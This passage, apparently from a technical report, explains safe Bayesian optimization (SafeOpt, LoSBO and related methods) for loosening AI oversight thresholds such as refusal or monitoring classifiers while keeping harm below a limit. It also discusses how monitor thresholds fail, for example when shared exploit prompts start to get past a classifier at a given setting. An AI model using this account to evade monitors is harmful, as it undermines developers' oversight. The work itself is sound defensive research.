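where K_A is the table of kernel values for those settings and det is the determinant. γ is the largest value this can take for the number of readings so far. If λ is 1, a first reading gains ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. A second reading at the same setting adds only 0.20, while one at a distant setting adds almost another 0.35. The band's multiplier grows with γ because noise can mislead the model about each new feature of the function that the readings reveal. The standard deviation usually shrinks faster than β grows, so the band still narrows where the developer has collected data.

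This term accounts for much of the increase in the multiplier that comes from choosing settings as the search goes along. When a researcher fixes all the settings beforehand, the multiplier can often grow much more slowly. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) constructed a kernel and a way of choosing settings for which the multiplier has to grow with √γ. This proved that adaptive searches can't achieve the slower growth researchers had hoped for with every kernel. It is still unknown whether a smaller multiplier would be enough for the squared exponential kernel.

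The fourth quantity, δ, is the probability that the band fails somewhere during the search. It affects β only through the square root of a logarithm, so a much smaller δ widens the band only slightly. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe calculated β from 50 noisy readings, using the information in the actual data instead of the maximum. For the squared exponential kernel, β was 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. Making δ a thousand times smaller widened the band by only 16%. In the correctly specified experiments, the band contained the function in all 10,000 repetitions for each of the 50 functions, even at δ = 0.1, which would have allowed about 1,000 failures per function. Those functions were artificial, but the result suggests that the band is quite cautious when its assumptions hold.

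That caution is costly for a developer with little data. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires λ to be slightly above 1 whatever the real noise is, which gives precise readings too little weight. A variant that Hu and Simchi-Levi state allows any positive λ:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + ln(1/δ)) )

Suppose the developer has one reading of 5 at s = 0.2, based on 100 million actions. The noise is half a point, or 0.1 units, so R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The information gain is ½ ln 101, or about 2.31. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, and with the noise treated as normal,

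β = 2 + √( 2(2.31 + 3.00) ) ≈ 5.3

At s = 0.2, the band is about 5.0 ± 2.6 points. Its upper edge reaches the limit of 10 at about s = 0.23, so under these assumptions, 100 million actions justify loosening the threshold by only 0.03. If the reading had been exact, β would have been 2 and the upper edge would have stayed below 10 until about s = 0.29.

### Separate models for harm and usefulness

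So far the model has covered only harm, but the developer loosens a threshold to make the system more useful. The original SafeOpt used one function for both safety and performance, and counted a setting as safe if its performance was high enough. That works for some problems, but if performance means usefulness, an oversight threshold that lets everything through would score very well and be counted as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a similar conflict in robotics, where an aggressive controller can follow a path accurately on average and still exceed the machine's limits.

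They therefore model performance and each safety constraint as separate functions, and measure all of them in each trial. For a threshold, one model could predict the share of harmless requests that get through and another g(s). The search would maximise the first while keeping the upper edge of the second below h. A developer who wants a separate limit on the probability of a disaster can add a third model, if they can measure that probability.

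A single β can cover all the models at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat them as one large function with an extra input that labels which quantity is being predicted, and apply Chowdhury and Gopalan's result to that. The failure probability δ then covers every band together. The price is a wider band, since three models produce three readings per trial and the information term has to count them all. (Berkenkamp and colleagues, like Srinivas and colleagues, write the multiplier as √β, so their β is the square of the one here.)

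The usefulness model would improve much faster than the harm model, because false alarms are much easier to count than misses. The kernel can link the models so that readings of one also inform the other, which is attractive because looser thresholds tend to raise both usefulness and harm. But if the assumed link is wrong, plentiful data about harmless requests could narrow the uncertainty band for harm without any evidence about harm. Keeping the models independent is safer unless a developer has good evidence for the link.

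## Safe Bayesian optimization step by step

A developer can use a confidence band for harm to identify which untried settings are probably safe, but they still have to decide which of those to try next. If they keep returning to settings near the starting point, they may never find out how far they could safely loosen the threshold. SafeOpt combines a rule for certifying settings as safe with a rule for choosing among them.

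### One round of SafeOpt

Besides a kernel, a limit h and a safe seed, SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is a bound on how fast harm can change per unit of s. If L is 20, then moving the threshold by 0.1 changes harm by at most 2 points. Let uₜ(s) and lₜ(s) be the upper and lower edges of the harm band at setting s in round t. Each round has five steps:

1. Certify more settings. A setting s′ joins the safe set if some setting s already in it satisfies uₜ(s) + L|s − s′| ≤ h.
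2. Find the certified settings that might be best. Their usefulness could, according to its own band, match or beat the highest usefulness that the model guarantees anywhere in the safe set.
3. Find the certified settings that might enlarge the safe set. A setting s qualifies if lₜ(s) + L|s − s′| ≤ h for some uncertified s′, because harm at the bottom of the band would then be low enough to certify s′.
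4. From these two groups, try the setting with the widest band.
5. Add the new readings and recompute the bands, keeping the tightest bounds found so far at each setting.

The first trial has to be at the seed, because SafeOpt starts only with the guarantee that the seed's harm is at most h, which isn't enough to certify any other setting. The developer can stop when the widest band in step 4 is narrower than some tolerance ε, and then use the certified setting with the highest guaranteed usefulness.

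Trying settings just because they might enlarge the safe set can help find better ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, which does this, with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest plausible performance. They ran both on 100 random functions, from 100 starting points each. The simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes skipped unpromising settings near the limit and so never found the better ones beyond them.

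### The search with L = 20

In the running example, harm is 3 + 10s and the limit is 10, so the boundary is at s = 0.7. The developer doesn't know this, but suppose they have good reason to believe that harm changes by at most 20 points per unit of s, twice the true rate. Suppose also that readings are exact, so the upper bound at a tried setting is the reading itself.

The developer starts at s = 0.1 and measures a harm of 4, which is 6 points below the limit. Harm can rise by at most 20 points per unit of s, so it can't exceed the limit within 6/20 = 0.3 of the starting point, and SafeOpt certifies every setting from 0 to 0.4. The developer next tries the loosest of these settings because it is the most useful and the least certain.

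| Setting tried | Harm measured | Room below the limit | Certified up to | Remaining gap to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| 0.625 | 9.25 | 0.75 | 0.6625 | 0.0375 |

From any setting s, the next step has length

(10 − (3 + 10s)) / 20 = (0.7 − s) / 2

which is half the distance to the boundary. The search therefore gets as close to 0.7 as the developer likes without ever crossing it, and six steps bring it within 0.01. A more cautious L slows it down, because each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 10/L. With L = 100, the same progress takes 39 steps. With L below 10, the search could overshoot.

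After measuring a harm of 7 at s = 0.4, the developer had worried that harm might pass 10 before s reached 0.5. Harm would have to rise by more than 30 points per unit of s to do that, which L = 20 rules out. The developer can raise s further than the readings alone would justify only because they have assumed that this limit holds at settings they haven't tried.

SafeOpt's proof covers a finite list of settings, and the gaps between them can stop the search slightly early. If the settings are 0.01 apart, the search ends at 0.69, because harm there is 9.9 and one more step could add as much as 0.2.

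When readings are noisy, a Gaussian process provides the upper bound uₜ(s) and uses readings at neighbouring settings to refine each estimate. The developer doesn't need one when readings are exact. For the earlier noisy reading of 5 at s = 0.2, based on 100 million actions, the upper edge of the band was about 7.7, which is 2.3 points below the limit. With L = 20, SafeOpt certifies settings up to about 0.32.

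The band alone justified going only as far as 0.23. The Lipschitz constant L lets the search go further because it adds a stronger assumption than the bound B = 2 on the function's complexity, which alone would let harm rise by up to 50 points per unit. Sui and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't trust any value of L can certify settings from the band alone.

### Why the search stays safe

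The safety argument rests on four premises:

1. The seed is safe, so g(s) ≤ h at the starting setting.
2. Harm changes no faster than a known bound. For every pair of settings, |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L|s − s′|, and the RKHS norm of g is at most B.
3. Readings are graded, meaning that they show how much harm a setting causes, and their noise averages to zero and is bounded.
4. The harm function stays the same throughout the search.

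Given the bound B, the premises about noise and a fixed harm function make the confidence band valid, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, uₜ(s) is at least g(s) at every setting in every round. The rest of the argument is a proof by induction that, if this holds, the first certified setting and every later one are safe.

The first certified setting is the seed, which is safe by premise 1. Now suppose that every setting certified so far is safe and that SafeOpt certifies a new one, s′. It must have found a certified setting s with uₜ(s) + L|s − s′| ≤ h. Therefore

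g(s′) ≤ g(s) + L|s − s′| ≤ uₜ(s) + L|s − s′| ≤ h

The first inequality is the limit on how fast harm can change, the second holds because the band is valid, and the third is the certification rule. So s′ is also safe. Since SafeOpt tries only certified settings, it never tries an unsafe one.

The argument can fail only if the band fails somewhere, and the probability of that is at most δ for the whole search, so errors do not build up along the chain, however long it gets.

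The chain of inequalities requires the upper bound at s to be valid, but it doesn't require s to be safe. The seed still has to be safe because the developer takes the first reading there, before they have any evidence about harm.

The third premise allows only some kinds of noise. Sui and colleagues required noise to stay within a fixed range, and Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended the proof to sub-Gaussian noise. Under either version, a reading that shows only whether a disaster happened would give the search almost no warning as it approached the limit.

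The fourth premise matters because SafeOpt never discards a bound. If harm at a setting later rises, the setting stays certified as safe based on outdated readings.

### The best reachable setting

SafeOpt promises to find only the best setting that it can reach safely. To define this, Sui and colleagues imagine a search that has learned the harm at every certified setting to within ε. From a safe set S, such a search could expand to

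R(S) = S ∪ { s′ : g(s) + ε + L|s − s′| ≤ h for some s in S }

Starting from the seed and applying this rule until no new settings join gives the reachable set. A search that can determine harm only to within ε, and uses only L to assess untried settings, can never certify a setting outside this set as safe.

If ε is half a point in the running example, the expansion stops at s = 0.65, where true harm is 9.5 and the half point of uncertainty leaves no margin below the safety limit. The developer therefore gives up the last 0.05. The loss can be much larger when a wide enough unsafe stretch separates the seed from the best setting.

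The theorem also says how long the search might take. In the notation used here, SafeOpt finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one by the first round t that satisfies

t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of settings that would be reachable with exact readings, and C is 8/ln(1 + 1/λ). With settings 0.01 apart, N is 70 in the example. A tolerance of half a point is 0.1 units, and a noise variance of λ = 0.01 makes the right-hand side about 12,300. The multiplier β is at least 2 and the information gain γ at least 2.3, so t must be more than 110,000, with 100 million actions for each reading.

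This is a worst-case bound, and real searches usually finish far sooner. But the theorem's guarantee of a good answer is much less useful in practice than its guarantee of safety, which holds from the first trial, because it may apply only after more trials than anyone could run.

### Variants of SafeOpt

Later algorithms mostly keep the certification rule and change how the search chooses its next trial.

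SafeOpt-MC, Berkenkamp and colleagues' version with separate models, certifies a setting only if it meets every constraint, and the induction works for each constraint separately. SafeOpt-MC chooses the widest band across all its models, so its choices depend on the units. If usefulness ranged over thousands of points and harm over ten, the search would devote nearly all its trials to usefulness. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the models to prevent this.

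Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) avoid the comparison in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their method, StageOpt, first expands the safe set as far as it can, ignoring usefulness, and then runs ordinary Bayesian optimization inside it. They tested it on 30 random pairs of usefulness and safety functions in each of several scenarios, with ten starting points per pair. The safe set grew at least as fast as under SafeOpt, and StageOpt found good settings sooner.

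The two-stage design suits oversight thresholds in one respect, because harm takes much longer to measure than usefulness and a developer could devote the first stage entirely to measuring it. But the first stage may use those slow measurements on parts of the safe set that contain no useful settings.

GoOSE is designed to avoid that waste. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents it as an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that has no safety rule of its own. The optimizer proposes a setting that might still turn out to be safe. If GoOSE has already certified that setting, the developer tries it. Otherwise GoOSE takes readings at certified settings that could help certify the proposed one. It stops when it has certified the proposal or established that it can't do so at the chosen accuracy, in which case the optimizer proposes another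 setting. The safety guarantee is the same as before, whatever the optimizer proposes.

In tests on 40 random functions with one input and ten with two, GoOSE approached the best setting faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two inputs, because the safe set then has a longer boundary and more of it is irrelevant. However, Turchetta and colleagues used the same function for safety and performance in these tests, so the best settings were also the safest. These settings were far from the limit, and exploring the boundary mostly wasted time.

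GoOSE would probably save little when tuning a single oversight threshold. Loosening a threshold usually makes the system both more useful and more harmful, so the best setting lies at the boundary of the safe region and the search has to go there anyway. GoOSE might help more when tuning several thresholds at once, such as one for each subject area, because many combinations on the boundary would be safe but useless.

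Apart from safety, the guarantees for SafeOpt and StageOpt concern the setting the search ends with, not the system's performance during the search. GoOSE can also limit the total performance lost during the search if the optimizer it is attached to has such a limit. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proves a similar limit for a self-contained algorithm. The algorithm first tries random settings from the seed set, then always tries the certified setting with the highest plausible payoff. It needs no Lipschitz constant, but its guarantee is for harm functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process, so it gives a developer who faces one fixed function weaker assurance than SafeOpt does.

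### Trials on recorded data and drones

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on recorded data, so the tests put nobody at risk. In one test, SafeOpt recommended films to users whose ratings were already on file, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the overall average. In another, it chose among 126 electrode configurations that researchers had already tried on rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, while ordinary Bayesian optimization soon made one.

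The first trial on a real robot followed soon after. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two numbers that determine how a small drone corrects its position. In each experiment, the drone had to move one metre, and the researchers scored its flight over five seconds. They had 10,000 combinations to choose from, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. The search began with a poor but stable controller and ran 30 experiments, none of which broke the safety limit. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with an unstable controller, because the model was least certain about it.

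The researchers could not set the limit exactly at the starting controller's performance, because that would have left no room to certify its neighbours as safe. Similarly, a developer who insists that harm must never exceed its present level can't use SafeOpt to loosen an oversight threshold.

A later drone trial, which used a more complex controller, shows how the method can fail when the safety measure is wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues at first defined safety as good enough performance, measured by how closely the drone followed its target position. This favoured aggressive controllers, which also amplify sensor errors, and the search ended in a serious crash. They then added a separate limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the search stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. A severity score that leaves out some kind of harm could mislead a developer in the same way, because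 SafeOpt limits only the harm the score measures.

In another experiment, the team tuned the drone to fly in a circle at one metre per second, then used the data to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second. Because the kernel modelled similar speeds as having similar effects, data from slow flights helped to certify controllers for faster ones. A developer might apply evidence from one group of users to another in the same way, but only if the two groups are similar and at least one setting is already known to be safe for the new group.

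The drone trials used a version of SafeOpt that the 2015 theorem does not cover. The researchers dropped the Lipschitz constant and set the band at two standard deviations. They had to change something, because the original theorem's multiplier would be more than 130 for the single reading in the running example, and a band that wide would certify nothing. But Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search.

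*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) found that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3. It concludes that this often invalidates the guarantee but may still make the search usefully cautious. It also cites a study in which a badly specified Gaussian process led to safety violations.

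### The spinal cord trial

The paper that introduced StageOpt reports a test on a patient who was paralysed in all four limbs and had a 32-electrode implant that stimulated the spinal cord. The aim was to find a pattern of stimulation that helped the patient grip. Bad patterns can be painful and set back rehabilitation.

The team ran 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, and for each pattern the team searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. According to Sui and colleagues, StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400, the patterns it chose worked better than the best one the physicians had found.

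This is encouraging, because a real patient could have been hurt and the search still found something better than expert judgement had. But one search on one patient is little evidence of how often such a search would include an unsafe trial. Even if the 564 trials had been independent, the rule of three would only put the rate of unsafe trials below about 1 in 190. The safe region was also the physicians' judgement, since nobody could test the patterns outside it.

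The StageOpt analysis assumes that the patient's condition and responses stay the same throughout the ten weeks of treatment, even though the treatment is meant to improve them.

### Use on language models

None of these trials involved a language model. It remains unconfirmed whether anyone has published a use of safe Bayesian optimization on a language model's refusal or monitoring threshold. The review by Stenger and colleagues would not include one, because it covers only control and robotics, with examples such as drones, legged robots, motor drives and car steering. Google DeepMind's published account of the Gemini probe and Anthropic's of Constitutional Classifiers++ describe setting thresholds from collected examples, not through a safe search in live use.

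The time each reading takes is one obstacle to this use. The drone produced a precise reading in five seconds, so its 30 experiments needed two and a half minutes of scored flight. In the running example, a reading accurate to about half a point takes 100 million actions, so 30 readings would take 3 billion.

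## The smoothness assumption

Even a developer who could use billions of actions for measurement would rely on an assumption about how smoothly harm changes between settings. If that assumption is wrong, the proof that the search is safe no longer applies.

### Two versions of the assumption

SafeOpt needs this assumption in two forms, a Lipschitz constant L and a bound B on the harm function's RKHS norm, which measures the complexity of the whole function.

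L is much easier to justify than a norm bound because it is only a limit on a slope. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the result is believable. They know of no way to derive a norm bound from the knowledge engineers usually have. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues explain that those a computer could apply to a function's values require exact values and give only lower bounds. These formulas don't suit a safe search, which needs an upper bound and has only noisy readings.

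### The effect of a wrong L

In the running example, true harm is 3 + 10s, so the smallest correct L is 10. The first reading is a harm of 4 at s = 0.1. This is 6 points below the limit, so it certifies every setting within 6/L of 0.1.

| Assumed L | Certified up to | True harm there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (the whole scale) | 13 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 4.6 |

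With L = 5, one reading is enough to certify the whole scale. The developer would probably next try s = 1, where harm is 13, because that setting is the most useful and the least certain.

Setting L too high keeps the search safe but slows it down. With L = 100, each step covers only a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.7, and getting within 0.01 would take 39 steps and 3.9 billion actions. It can also end the search early. If the settings are 0.01 apart, SafeOpt needs a margin of one point to certify the next setting, so the search stops at s = 0.61, whereas with L = 20 it would have reached 0.69.

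### Estimating L from data

A developer who had assumed L = 5 could have discovered the mistake by taking a second reading close to the first. Harm at s = 0.2 is 5, so it has risen at 10 points per unit. The developer might then be tempted to keep taking readings and let them determine L.

The slope between two readings is only a lower bound on L, and it describes only the stretch between them. To learn how steeply harm rises between 0.5 and 0.7, the developer has to take readings there, but needs L to know whether taking them is safe. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate L from data. Noise also makes the slope imprecise. If two readings taken 0.1 apart each have a standard error of half a point, the slope between them has a standard error of about 7 points per unit, compared with a true slope of 10.

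Logs of ordinary traffic can supply half of the answer. If users behave the same way at both settings, loosening the threshold from s to s′ changes the outcome only for requests whose scores lie in between, so

g(s′) − g(s) = (number of requests in between) × (average harm from each)

The developer can count the actions a looser threshold would newly allow without letting any of them through, but can't count the harm they would cause. Suppose that 1,000 of every million actions have scores between the thresholds at s = 0.4 and s = 0.5, and that allowing them raises harm by 1 point per million actions. At 5 points per incident, one in 5,000 of the newly allowed actions causes an incident. If the developer assumed the worst case, in which every one of them does, they would have to allow for a rise of 5,000 points and set L at 50,000, and the search would hardly move. To justify a useful L,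 they need to know roughly what share of the newly allowed actions are harmful, which is what they were trying to find out.

### Tests with the wrong multiplier

Published implementations avoid needing B by fixing β, the multiplier in the confidence band, at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested how this affects safety on artificial functions with known norms.

They first tested the band itself, generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulating 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each. With β fixed at 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the band must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. One likely reason for the failures is that the readings covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band. Far from any reading, setting β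 to 2 amounts to assuming that the function stays within 2 units of the prior mean, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

A band can fail without causing an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set L at 10% above each function's steepest slope, so a low L can't explain the failures. In the table, an unsafe run is one with at least one unsafe trial. The final score is how far above the safety limit the chosen setting performed, as a percentage of the best possible.

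| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs mentioned earlier were on the worst of the 100 functions. SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, but with the norm bound at 2.5, the failure rate on that one was 13 times the 1% that the researchers had allowed. The average failure rate was 0.86%, which is within the limit, but a developer faces one harm function and can't tell beforehand whether it is typical or bad.

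With the correct bound B, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials in a million runs, but in nearly a third of them it never got started. Doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds, so a developer who doesn't know B can't just pick a large value to be safe.

Nor can they find a good β by trial and error, because the errors would be the failures they are trying to avoid.

### LoSBO

The solution that Fiedler and colleagues propose is an algorithm called LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, which does not use B at all. After a reading y at setting s, LoSBO certifies another setting s′ if

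y + E + L|s − s′| ≤ h

where E is the most by which a reading can understate the true harm. The assumption that replaces the norm bound is therefore a known limit on the noise. The proof takes one line. True harm at s is at most y + E, and harm at s′ is at most L|s − s′| higher. If E and L are correct and the first setting is safe, LoSBO will certainly never try an unsafe one.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which certified setting to try next. A poorly chosen kernel or β can waste trials without making any of them unsafe.

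In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always got started, and had an average final score of 90.9%, better than any version of SafeOpt. But it loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some functions, although they never saw this happen. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had calculated L from the function itself. With an L of 5 in the running example, LoSBO would go over the limit just as SafeOpt does.

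The limit on noise, E, is hard to guarantee when the readings are counts of incidents. A developer might happen to see no incidents at a setting where harm is high, so only an E as large as the true harm is certain to hold. In practice, the developer would have to choose an E that the error rarely exceeds, and the guarantee would again hold only with high probability. For the earlier noisy reading of 5 at s = 0.2, the standard deviation was half a point, so setting E at 2 points allows for an error of four standard deviations. With L = 20, LoSBO then certifies settings up to 0.35, slightly further than SafeOpt's 0.32.

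A safe setting close to the limit will sometimes produce a reading above it by chance, which looks like a failure and could lead to an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to prevent these false alarms. Here, that would bring the certified settings back to 0.25.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering of a real car. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and avoid turning too sharply after a simulated disturbance. With each controller parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, the team assumed that the largest deviation from the path would change by at most 4 metres per unit when tuning one parameter and 10 when tuning three. They based these figures on simulations and expert knowledge. The car broke neither limit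 in 15 trials with one parameter and 13 with three, and tuning one parameter improved its performance by 70%.

Twenty-eight trials without a violation are weak evidence of safety, because the violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10. The trials are more useful as an example of how engineers choose L. Menn and colleagues accept that practitioners usually can't prove such an assumption and have to judge whether it is realistic. Car engineers can judge this well because their simulators use roughly the same physics as the car. Probably no AI developer has an equally reliable simulator of the people who will try to misuse its system.

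### Estimating the norm

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm bound, B, but estimates it from data. It generates many random functions that agree with the readings so far, apart from noise, and requires B to exceed their average norm by a margin that allows for sampling error. This replaces the assumption of a known bound with the assumption that the random functions are, on average, at least as complex as the true one.

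The estimate becomes less cautious as data accumulate. For a function with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B fell from 5.71 with 5 readings to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few readings. They proved that the estimate is reliable but did not prove that the whole search is safe.

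*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) later added a safety proof. This version assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the artificial ones. If so, the true function is unlikely to be more complex than nearly all of them. The method generates 1,000 random functions, discards the most complex as outliers (up to just under 80 at the experiments' settings), and takes the largest remaining norm as B.

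In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm of only two, but the guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. At the settings used in the experiments, it provides 99% confidence that the whole search is safe with a probability of at least 89%. Most developers would want a higher probability if the failure were serious.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption implies access to the process that generates the true function. For oversight thresholds, a developer would need to generate artificial harm functions that resemble real ones, but hardly anyone has measured a real one. The estimate of B is also circular in the same way as the estimate of L. The readings come only from settings that are already certified, and the random functions fill in the rest of the scale with whatever variety the developer built into them. If none of these functions rises steeply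 above s = 0.5, B may not allow for a steep rise there.

### Sampling the noise or the whole function

A related method, from *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), drops the requirement that noise be sub-Gaussian, which incident counts do not meet. It assumes instead that the developer can draw samples of the noise, and it uses the largest of many samples as a bound. It still requires a known norm, so it doesn't help a developer who is unsure how smooth harm is.

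Simulation could still help with incident counts. The noise in a count depends on the true harm, which the developer doesn't know. But the developer could simulate the noise for a setting exactly at the limit, where it would be larger than at any safer setting.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither L nor B. The developer specifies a way of generating random functions, and the algorithm generates many that agree with the readings. The highest and lowest values of these functions at each setting become the edges of the band. The method instead assumes that the true function comes from the same source as the random ones.

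Only this method allows for sudden jumps, and only if the developer's random functions contain them. The researchers demonstrated this by drawing a band around a function built from Haar wavelets, which are step-shaped. They did not run a safe search on such a function. Their search on real equipment, a pendulum that a motorised arm had to keep upright, assumed functions without jumps, and all 20 trials were safe.

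The guarantee covers each trial separately, so at the 90% level used in the experiments, the chance that 20 independent trials were all safe could be as low as 12%. Tokmak and colleagues leave open what happens when the true function does not come from the assumed source, which is the case that would worry a developer most.

### Whether harm is smooth in an oversight threshold

LoSBO's proof also holds under a weaker assumption than a fixed L. Harm could rise very steeply over short distances, as long as the possible change shrinks to zero as two settings get closer. This assumption still rules out jumps, so a developer who wants to use LoSBO or SafeOpt has to ask whether loosening a threshold slightly could raise harm by a large amount.

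The harm from a single request can jump suddenly as the developer loosens the threshold, because the system blocks the request at every setting up to a certain point and then allows it. Harm changes smoothly only when the developer averages over many harmful requests whose scores are well spread out, so that each small loosening lets through only a few more of them. This condition is fairly plausible for accidents with coding agents, which happen to many users in different projects for different reasons.

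Some scores don't allow small changes to the threshold. Claude Code interrupts its agent after three denied actions in a row, and there is no setting between three and four. A grader that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 has the same problem, because loosening the threshold by one grade lets through everything that received that grade.

Scores that could take any value may still cluster, because similar requests tend to get similar scores. At a single threshold, the Gemini probe's miss rate varied widely between sets of attack prompts, which suggests that some kinds of attack score lower than others. Copying can also cause clusters. If somebody posts a prompt that gets past the check, others may send thousands of nearly identical requests, all with about the same score. An exploit that the system blocks at s = 0.49 could then work for everybody at s = 0.5.

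Harm may also be least smooth where it is highest. Tokmak and colleagues expect this in control systems and give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a resting point by a constant at every step. If the constant is 0.9999, the distance slowly shrinks toward zero, but if it is 1.0001, the distance grows without limit and is about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps.

An exploit could spread similarly. Suppose each successful use leads to 0.9 more on average, because people share what worked. One original success then produces ten in total. At an average of 0.99 it produces 100, and at 1 or above there is no limit. A slightly looser threshold could raise that average by making copies more likely to succeed, so harm could climb very steeply even if no cluster of scores made it jump. A developer who had measured harm only at strict thresholds would have seen it rise gently.

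### A jump that defeats the certificate

Suppose that a single exploit starts to work at s = 0.5 in the running example, and adds 4 points of harm from there on:

g(s) = 3 + 10s when s is below 0.5

g(s) = 7 + 10s when s is 0.5 or above

At 5 points per incident, the exploit causes four extra incidents in every 5 million actions. One widely copied prompt could easily cause that many. Harm rises from just under 8 immediately below a setting of 0.5 to 12 at 0.5, so only settings below 0.5 are now safe.

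The developer doesn't know about the exploit and assumes L = 20, twice the slope of the readings so far. The first two readings, at s = 0.1 and s = 0.4, are the same as they were without the exploit, so they give no sign of it, and the developer again certifies settings up to 0.55. When the developer tries 0.55, harm is 12.5.

A somewhat larger L only delays the failure. With L = 100, the search crosses 0.5 on its eleventh step and reaches a setting where harm is about 12.1. Readings just below 0.5 always leave about 2 points of room, so the search keeps moving forward.

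An L large enough to be correct would prevent the failure but stop the search much too early. If the settings are 0.01 apart, harm rises by 4.1 points between 0.49 and 0.5, so L has to be at least 410. SafeOpt then needs 4.1 points of room to certify the next setting, and it runs out at s = 0.3. Putting the settings closer together doesn't help, because L has to rise to match.

A norm bound can't solve the problem either. With the squared exponential kernel, every function with a finite norm is continuous, and no continuous curve can stay within less than 2 points of a function that jumps by 4 points. So no value of B allows the close approximation that was possible for the straight line.

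A more direct remedy is to leave a margin for jumps. If the developer can justify a limit J on the total size of all the jumps in harm, they can certify s′ from s only when

u(s) + J + L|s − s′| ≤ h

where u(s) is the upper bound on harm at s. The safety proof works as before. With J = 4 and L = 20, the search approaches s = 0.3, the same place as with L = 410, but in far fewer steps.

The developer can narrow down J by running known exploits through the classifier and noting the setting at which each would get through. This requires no live trials, and it would have revealed the exploit at 0.5 if anyone had already discovered it. J then has to cover only the exploits that nobody has found yet. If the risk is a coding agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files, a developer might be able to put a believable limit on the harm from those exploits. But if the risk is that a model helps someone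 with a weapon, one undiscovered exploit could do more harm than the limit h allows. J would then be larger than h, and the rule could not certify any setting beyond the starting point.

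## The known safe start, and whether stricter is always safer

A search that can't certify anything beyond its starting point is still safe if the starting point is safe. SafeOpt and LoSBO both assume that the starting point is safe, because neither can check.

### Why a search needs a safe seed

The developer has no readings before the first trial, and assumptions about smoothness alone can't show that the trial is safe. Suppose harm were 11 at every setting in the running example, where the limit is 10. Any first trial would then be unsafe, but L does not rule this case out, because a function that never changes satisfies every Lipschitz constant. Sui and colleagues write that without any knowledge of the function, "we do not even know where to start", so they assume that the developer begins with at least one setting known to be safe.

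If a developer certifies settings from the confidence band alone, the prior mean takes the place of the seed. With exact readings and a norm bound of B = 2, the band before the first reading is the prior mean plus or minus 10 points. If the prior mean is 10, the upper edge is 20 everywhere and no setting qualifies. If the prior mean is 0, the upper edge is 10 and every setting qualifies, including s = 1, where true harm is 13.

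### Two islands

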